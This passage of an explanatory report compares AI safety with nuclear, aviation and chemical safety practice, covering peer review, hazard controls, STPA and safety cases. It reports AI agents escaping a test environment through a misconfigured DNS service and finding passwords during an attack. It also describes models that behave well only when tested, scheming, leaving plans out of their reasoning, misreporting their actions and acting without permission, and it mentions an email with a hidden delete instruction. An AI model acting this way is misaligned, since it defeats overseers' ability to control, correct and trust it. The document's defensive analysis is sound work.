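The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Teams of experts from different companies visit each plant, compare its work with the best practice they know, and report what they find. Victor says in KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?* that the system was informal and non-binding at first. Operators took part because they realised that a bad accident at any plant could destroy public confidence in all of them. Victor, who sits on the institute's advisory board, thinks it has succeeded because it concentrates on learning about risks and leaves punishment to the government.

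The record since then is good. No American commercial reactor has had a core melt since 1979, in more than 4,000 reactor-years of operation. If the true rate had been one melt per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of going that long without one would be only about 2%. At one per 4,000 reactor-years, the chance would be 37%, so the record doesn't rule out a rate that most people would still find alarming. Reactors also became more productive, generating about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and around 90% since the early 2000s.

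It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the institute, because the government regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators changed equipment and training. Peer review can also miss a serious fault. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The corrosion had developed over several years despite the institute's reviews and the government's inspections.

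Peer review did not prevent the Fukushima disaster in 2011 either, although a global version of the institute covered Japanese plants. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that Japanese nuclear governance had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious problems persisted while the formal procedures were in order. How the reviews are organised seems to matter less than whether operators act on bad news.

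### Why peer review may be harder for AI companies

Victor acknowledges several differences between AI companies and nuclear operators. AI companies will not want to lend their best engineers to inspect rivals or let rivals' engineers see their secrets. He suggests that a peer-review body could hire its own engineers, because enough good ones care about the problem. American electricity companies in 1979 mostly served separate territories, so an operator lost little by helping another run its reactor well, but AI companies sell to the same customers, and a method that makes one company's model safer may also make it a better product.

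Victor worries more about the lack of a government threat to regulate. He told KPBS that almost every successful case of self-regulation involved a government ready to step in if the industry failed. For example, electricity companies built a system for keeping the grid reliable after a huge blackout in the north-eastern United States because they expected inflexible rules if they did not. The US federal government has signalled that it does not want to regulate AI. State laws put some pressure on companies, but their penalties of a few million dollars make them a weak substitute for the threat of federal regulation.

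Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Victor thinks the arrangement resembles the nuclear institute's reviews but lacks the independence such reviews need. The accord may be a better starting point for Victor's approach, since he recommends beginning with a few large American companies and its six signatories include the main ones. The signatories have agreed to meet and set standards but not to inspect each other, and a company that dislikes the findings can leave.

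A peer-review body could still be useful early on for sharing incident reports. If a company promptly told the others how its test environment had failed, they could check for the same weakness. This would require much less trust than showing a rival their training methods, and it would address the poor sharing of incident information that made the Three Mile Island accident worse than it needed to be.

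### Running AI companies as high-reliability organisations

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports, resigned and argued in The Atlantic in October 2026 that the company's culture was "broken" and that it was moving from one launch to the next without enough care. He wants AI companies to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* summarises his essay.

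This is close to the idea of a high-reliability organisation (HRO). In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, similarly recommends aviation's practice of investigating accidents to prevent a repeat instead of assigning blame. Such investigations encourage people to report their own mistakes.

The July attack gives the HRO argument some support. An organisation that treated small anomalies as signs of larger trouble, as HROs are supposed to, would probably not have resumed the tests in early July without understanding the overloaded service. The September escape might have lasted minutes instead of two hours if any engineer had been able to stop a suspicious run without permission, as any sailor can stop flying on an aircraft carrier.

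The main objection, which Leveson and others raised about aircraft carriers, is that the organisations in this research ran mature technology. Victor similarly argues that nuclear operators mostly faced the risks of running an existing technology, whereas AI companies also face the risks of inventing one. He suggests looking to fields such as genetic engineering for lessons about invention, because a laboratory can unintentionally create a dangerous organism.

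The objection is stronger against some HRO habits than others. A company can let any engineer halt a model, or investigate a strange event before continuing, without understanding the model well. Long rehearsal and detailed manuals, however, rely on knowing what correct operation looks like. A carrier's crew can check the settings for a landing because each aircraft has a known weight and a correct setting. But if several teams at an AI company judge whether a new model is safe, they may all rely on the same flawed test.

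Robinson warns that the newest models may be able to tell when someone is testing them and behave well only then, a problem carrier crews never had. Several layers of testing would add little protection if the model recognised them all. Redundancy in an AI company would therefore have to include safeguards that do not depend on judging the model's intentions, such as a barrier between the test environment and the internet.

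## Designing safety into AI systems

An AI company can design safety into the training that produces a model's behaviour and into the surroundings that limit what the model can do. A barrier between a test environment and the internet, for example, is ordinary engineering that people can design, build and inspect. The model is different because nobody writes down what it should do in each situation. Its developers choose training examples and a way of scoring its answers, and a training program then adjusts billions of numbers until the scores improve. An inspector cannot read those numbers as she would read the specification of a valve.

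### What counts as design

Training can build a hazard into an AI system. Kroll and colleagues describe an American healthcare model that helped pick high-risk patients for extra care. Its developers trained it on the cost of each patient's care, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But less money is spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers were explicitly worried about bias and still missed it. The model did what it was trained to do, and the fault lay in the target the developers chose, much as Boeing's lay in its software specification.

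Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a model can help with chemical or biological weapons because the text it was first trained on covers those subjects. Removing all of that text would remove the hazard, but they think there is too much text for anyone to do this completely.

The other choices concern the model's surroundings. Hendershot's four levels for chemical plants give a rough ranking:

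| Measure | Example | Level | What has to go right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not building | Cancel or postpone a training run | Inherent | The company keeps to its decision |
| Withholding tools and permissions | An agent that writes reports has no access to the payroll | Inherent | Nobody grants the access later |
| Making irreversible actions impossible | Deleted files stay recoverable for a month | Passive | Somebody notices the mistake in time |
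| Isolation | Training computers have no route to the internet | Passive | The barrier has no undiscovered gap |
| Automatic monitoring and cut-off | Software stops an agent that tries to leave its environment | Active | The monitor recognises the attempt and the cut-off works |
| Human approval | A person confirms each payment | Procedural | The person reads the request and understands it |
| Instructions to the model | "Ask before you delete anything" | Procedural | The model follows them |

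Several of OpenAI's changes since the July attack on Hugging Face belong in the upper rows. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company removed shared services that might have had weaknesses and cut back standing privileges, the permissions an account holds even when it doesn't need them. These changes follow Kletz's strategies of simplifying and minimising, because an agent cannot break into a service that has been removed.

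OpenAI now also trains its most capable models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Isolation ranks below removing a service because a barrier works only while it has no holes, as with the fire insulation in Kletz's example. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that in the September escape, the agent got through a badly configured DNS service, which looks up internet addresses.

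Monitoring depends on more things working, and it costs more to run. OpenAI's monitors check a model's internal activity at every word or part of a word it produces, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. This adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The company has also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The control is part of the shared infrastructure, so staff no longer have to build one into each research task. It would not have shortened the September incident much if, as California alleges, the two-hour delay came from people deciding what to do.

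People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, which weakens human approval as a safeguard. Kroll and colleagues note that a person who isn't actively in control becomes complacent and loses track of what is happening. They cite the Uber test car that killed a person pushing a bicycle in 2018 after its automated driving system failed to recognise the victim. Prosecutors charged the safety driver. Similarly, an office worker who has approved 500 sensible requests from an AI agent is unlikely to read the next one carefully.

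Training a model to behave well does not fit neatly into any row. It changes the source of the hazard, as an inherent measure does, but like an instruction, it works only if the model behaves as intended each time. Researchers disagree about how far to rely on it.

### An office agent that can delete customer records

STPA, Leveson's four-step method of finding hazards, suits this problem because analysts can use it without knowing how a model works inside. Suppose a furniture shop with 40,000 customers uses an AI agent to answer emails, correct addresses and sometimes delete customer records, since customers have a legal right to request deletion.

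In the first step, analysts list the losses the shop wants to avoid and the hazards that could cause them. One loss is that the shop permanently loses information it needs, such as who owes it money. Another is that it breaks the law by keeping data it should have erased. The matching hazards are that the system erases a record the shop still needs, and that it keeps a record a customer has asked to have erased. Analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint, such as "the system must not erase a record that the shop still needs".

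Next, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The manager sets permissions, a clerk gives the agent tasks, and the agent sends commands to the database. The database reports back to the agent, and the agent reports to the clerk. The drawing already shows a weakness, because the clerk learns what the agent deleted only from the agent.

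In the third step they take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA always asks about the same four cases:

| Case | The command "delete this record" |
| --- | --- |
| Not given | The agent overlooks a customer's request for erasure |
| Given when it should not be | The agent deletes a customer who still owes money |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent deletes a duplicate record before copying the newer address from it |
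| Applied for too long or stopped too soon | A bulk deletion continues after the clerk has cancelled it |

The fourth step is to work out why each of these might happen. The agent could delete a customer who still owes money in several ways:

- The clerk asks it to "clear out inactive customers". The agent takes this to mean anyone who hasn't ordered for a year, but the shop counts anyone with an unpaid bill as active.
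- The shop has moved its invoices to a new program that the agent cannot see, so the customer appears to owe nothing.
- The database is full, and the agent deletes old records to make room so that it can finish another task.
- A stranger sends an email containing a hidden instruction to delete the customer, and the agent follows it.

In the first two scenarios, nothing has broken and the agent has not disobeyed anyone. A search for faulty parts would miss the problem in both, as it would have missed the cause of the Mars Polar Lander crash.

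The analysts can now derive requirements. Two design requirements and two rules follow, with their effect if the model wrongly decides to delete 3,000 customers:

| Measure | Type | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The database lets the agent hide a record but not erase it. A separate program, which the agent cannot control, erases hidden records after 30 days. | Design | The shop can restore every record for 30 days |
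| The database accepts at most 20 such commands a day from the agent. | Design | The agent hides 20 records on the first day instead of 3,000 |
| The agent must ask the clerk before it removes a customer. | Rule | Fails if the model believes that the clerk's original request already gave permission |
| The clerk checks the hidden records every week and restores any that are there by mistake. | Rule | Works if the clerk does it |

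Both design requirements still work when the model makes this mistake, because they don't depend on its judgement. The rule that the agent must ask first may not, since the same misunderstanding can lead the agent to break it. The design also needs the weekly check, which the mistake doesn't affect but which depends on a person. If nobody looked for 30 days, the agent could hide 600 records, and the shop would then begin to lose them permanently. With weekly checks, no more than about 140 hidden records would be awaiting review at any time, and all of them would be recoverable.

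These requirements protect against mistakes better than against attacks. If the agent found an administrator's password, as the July agents found passwords at Hugging Face, it could erase records directly. The requirements also don't stop the agent from overlooking an erasure request, which would put the shop in breach of the law, and the daily limit could delay legitimate requests. To catch overlooked requests, the shop would need another measure, such as a list of open requests that the agent does not maintain. Analysts who considered only the deletions that should not happen would probably have missed this hazard.

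### What STPA has found in frontier AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a safety argument that other researchers had sketched for an AI system. Mylius reports that it revealed technical, human, organisational and operational causes that the sketch had not made explicit, including missing feedback. For example, security staff might lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when research managers objected. Engineers who tested only the model would not find this management problem.

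He also claims that because the method links each cause to a particular loss, analysts can see which parts of their work to redo when the system changes. He adds that the method can take little staff time. According to a report he cites, two Google engineers applied it part-time for five months to the reliability of an online service and found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

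There is still little evidence that STPA finds more than other methods. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so gaps were to be expected. Mylius had no second team analysing the same system by another method, and he accepts that other systematic approaches might find the same causes. He also worked from a published description, not a real company's system, and recommends that a developer run a small trial and record what it costs. STPA also does not produce probabilities. Mylius considers this acceptable because there is so little data on severe AI accidents, but it means a company has no figure to help it decide which of a hundred scenarios to deal with first.

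His account of current practice may matter more. In 2025 the frontier developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but none described a systematic way of looking for hazards. Such discussions can identify many hazards, but nobody can check afterwards which ones they missed.

### Whether researchers neglect design

Kroll and colleagues argue more broadly that AI researchers mostly improve components by training models to behave better, scoring them on benchmarks, attacking them to find weaknesses and adding filters. They think it is safer to design a system so that the dangerous points don't exist, and they write that current AI work "under-attend[s]" this approach. They support the claim with examples and lessons from past disasters, not a count of research projects, so it is uncertain how far researchers neglect design.

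Like Leveson, Kroll and colleagues argue that safe components can make an unsafe system. The furniture shop's agent could follow every instruction and still delete the wrong customers because "inactive" had two meanings. They also answer Perrow's worry that every added safeguard makes a system more complicated. They accept that a safeguard can add risk if engineers add it without an up-to-date model of the whole system, but argue that removing a hazard reduces both risk and complexity.

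One reply is that making a model behave better is itself a design measure. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the safety-engineering tradition, count training decisions among the ways to modify a design. They cite, for example, work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI-testing organisation, on scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. Training the models to reason about written safety rules before acting cut the risk from over 10% to under 1%. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar result from ordinary use. After a model took unwanted actions inside the company, OpenAI turned those incidents into tests and changed the training. It says that improving on the tests made the model's behaviour safer in use, though it is judging its own work.

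Training is the main safeguard for tasks in which a helpful action and a harmful one look the same from outside. For example, an agent that writes to customers has to be able to send emails, and no list of permissions will stop it from sending a cruel or false one. To prevent an agent from deleting data, a limit in the database is more dependable than any training, because an engineer can test the limit directly and it stays the same when the company replaces the model.

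That last advantage matters because a new model can behave worse than the old one. In September OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and sometimes went ahead without asking permission, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. At the furniture shop, those faults would have made both the agent's ask-first rule and the reports the clerk relies on unreliable, but the 30-day delay and the daily limit would still have worked.

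### Safety cases for AI

A safety case could combine these measures, since its writer has to explain why the training, barriers and monitoring are enough together. The idea reached AI in about 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. AISI, the British government's AI institute, planned sketches of such cases the same year. It thought a simple argument was enough for the models of the time, because tests showed they lacked the ability to do certain kinds of severe harm. That argument no longer works for hacking, because in August 2026 OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities.

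OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. The paper says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so its immediate proposal is less rigorous.

The document would cover three layers. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises them:

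- Training: staff and AI agents look for faulty tasks that reward cheating, and the scoring penalises models that exploit them.
- Containment: partly trained versions of the model try to break out of the test environment so that engineers can close the gaps. Records of what agents did go into storage that nobody can alter.
- Monitoring: an urgent alert reaches a person on call, and the run pauses automatically before it leads to harm.

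*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes how OpenAI would review the document. A member of another team looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissenting report that the training team must answer. The document then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If someone finds a new flaw that undermines the argument, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that relied on that argument.

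The dissenting report addresses confirmation bias, Leveson's main objection to safety cases. AI researchers share this worry, and *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* includes a contributor's warning that the format may reward motivated reasoning. But Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an official devil's advocate had little effect when the others could see that the dissent was not sincere. A dissenter at OpenAI would have an advantage over those devil's advocates because the training team has to reply and the reviewers can stop the run.

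The vetoes are stronger than anything BP or OceanGate had, but everyone who holds one works for OpenAI. OceanGate's first director of engineering refused to sign off a hull, and his chief executive dismissed him. The US Navy avoids this problem by giving technical approval to an authority that the programme manager does not control. OpenAI would open its safety documents to an oversight committee and auditors, which helps, but its summary of the plan gives neither a veto. By November the company said it had introduced safety cases and that it required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next.

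Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases in general are poorly supported. Their main criticism is that most begin too late. A developer trains a model, tests it, finds nothing alarming and argues that it is safe to release. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, but they base their argument that an engine is safe mainly on their design decisions. A proper safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired, so its findings can change the design. One written at the end of development can easily become a paperwork exercise, like the one Haddon-Cave found behind the loss of the Nimrod.

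They have more specific complaints:

- Some cases skip the argument. In one published template, evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no reasoning to connect the two.
- Some definitions count only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. It is then unclear whether a model that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard before it reaches that scale.
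- Other industries derive safety requirements from agreed standards, and frontier AI has few.

They also want developers to try to eliminate each hazard before trying to reduce its risk, as in the hierarchy of controls. For the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon, developers would ask what to leave out of the training data before asking which requests to block.

The criticism that safety cases come too late applies to much of the published work, but less to Buhl and colleagues, who included development in their proposal from the start. OpenAI's September guidelines partly address it by moving the case earlier, to training. But they cover only training with reinforcement learning and leave out release, so the argument about a model would still be split into separate pieces, which Feakins and colleagues also criticize. Feakins and colleagues propose instead a worked diagram of an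 argument, supported by existing research, but they have not yet tried it on a company's model. As in offshore oil, the better reason to adopt safety cases is that they seem to make firms find more hazards.

### Where the comparison with engineering is weakest

#### No accepted specification

An engineer can test a tank's shut-off valve because everybody agrees on what it should do, but there is no agreed test for whether an AI system "acts helpfully and never exceeds its authority". Kroll and colleagues explain that developers specify an AI model by example instead of by procedure, and say that machine-learning teams have widely abandoned writing requirements first. They leave open whether Leveson's methods need to change to deal with this.

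The shop's database shows how to avoid part of the problem. "The agent's account cannot erase a record" is a precise requirement that anyone can check, even though nobody has specified how the model should behave. This works for an agent with one job because the analysts can list what the shop could lose. The makers of a general assistant that millions of people use for different purposes cannot write such a list, so they have to rely more on the model's behaviour.

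#### Tests that cannot cover open-ended use

Safety researcher Joshua Clymer points out that a fault can be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. If an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks, a company that tests it on 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Over a million customer tasks, the agent will do the disastrous thing about 100 times. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

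Even that calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. When OpenAI let staff use a model built for long tasks, it saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed, and paused access. It concluded that tests should match the length and variety of real work, and added a monitor that can pause a session until the user decides whether to continue. To check it, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor. That is encouraging, but OpenAI built its safeguards after studying those failures, so the replay is weak evidence about kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet.

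#### Models that behave differently when tested

David Robinson warned that models can behave well only when they recognise a test. If a model does this, clean tests are not a sample of its ordinary behaviour, so statistical estimates based on them are invalid, and thirty thousand clean tests would be no more informative than a thousand. OpenAI's guidelines ask developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to set a level above which a run cannot proceed.

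The guidelines also protect a source of evidence about the models' intentions. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to catch. But if automated graders could see the reasoning and penalized it, a model might learn to leave the plan out and cheat anyway, so OpenAI recommends that the graders not see the reasoning. Written reasoning is a little like Kletz's translucent tank, but it is less reliable because a model can leave things out.

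Isolation avoids this difficulty except when engineers have to test the isolation itself. OpenAI has its strongest models try to escape from its research systems. If none succeeds, the barrier may be sound, or a model may not have tried its hardest.

#### Capabilities that appear only after training

An AI company has to build the test environment before it knows what the model inside will be able to do, whereas the builders of a chemical plant know what will be in the tanks before they decide how thick to make the walls. For example, OpenAI determined on 7 August that its model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and only then extended its strictest monitoring to every use of the model with tools. Staff had already been working with Astra under weaker controls.

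A company can build for the worst case, or it can increase the scale in stages. While its largest planned run was on hold in August, OpenAI carried out smaller training runs to assess the models' behaviour and check its safeguards, much as a chemical firm might build a pilot plant first. This method works only if the smaller runs reveal how the large one will behave, which OpenAI itself doubts. It says safety cases for AI cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

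If neither the tests nor the smaller runs settle the question, the remaining design choice is to delay building the model. A company that delays alone falls behind its rivals. In a post from late 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a series of thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. According to an AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not yet specify where the threshold lies or what a developer would have to show to pass.
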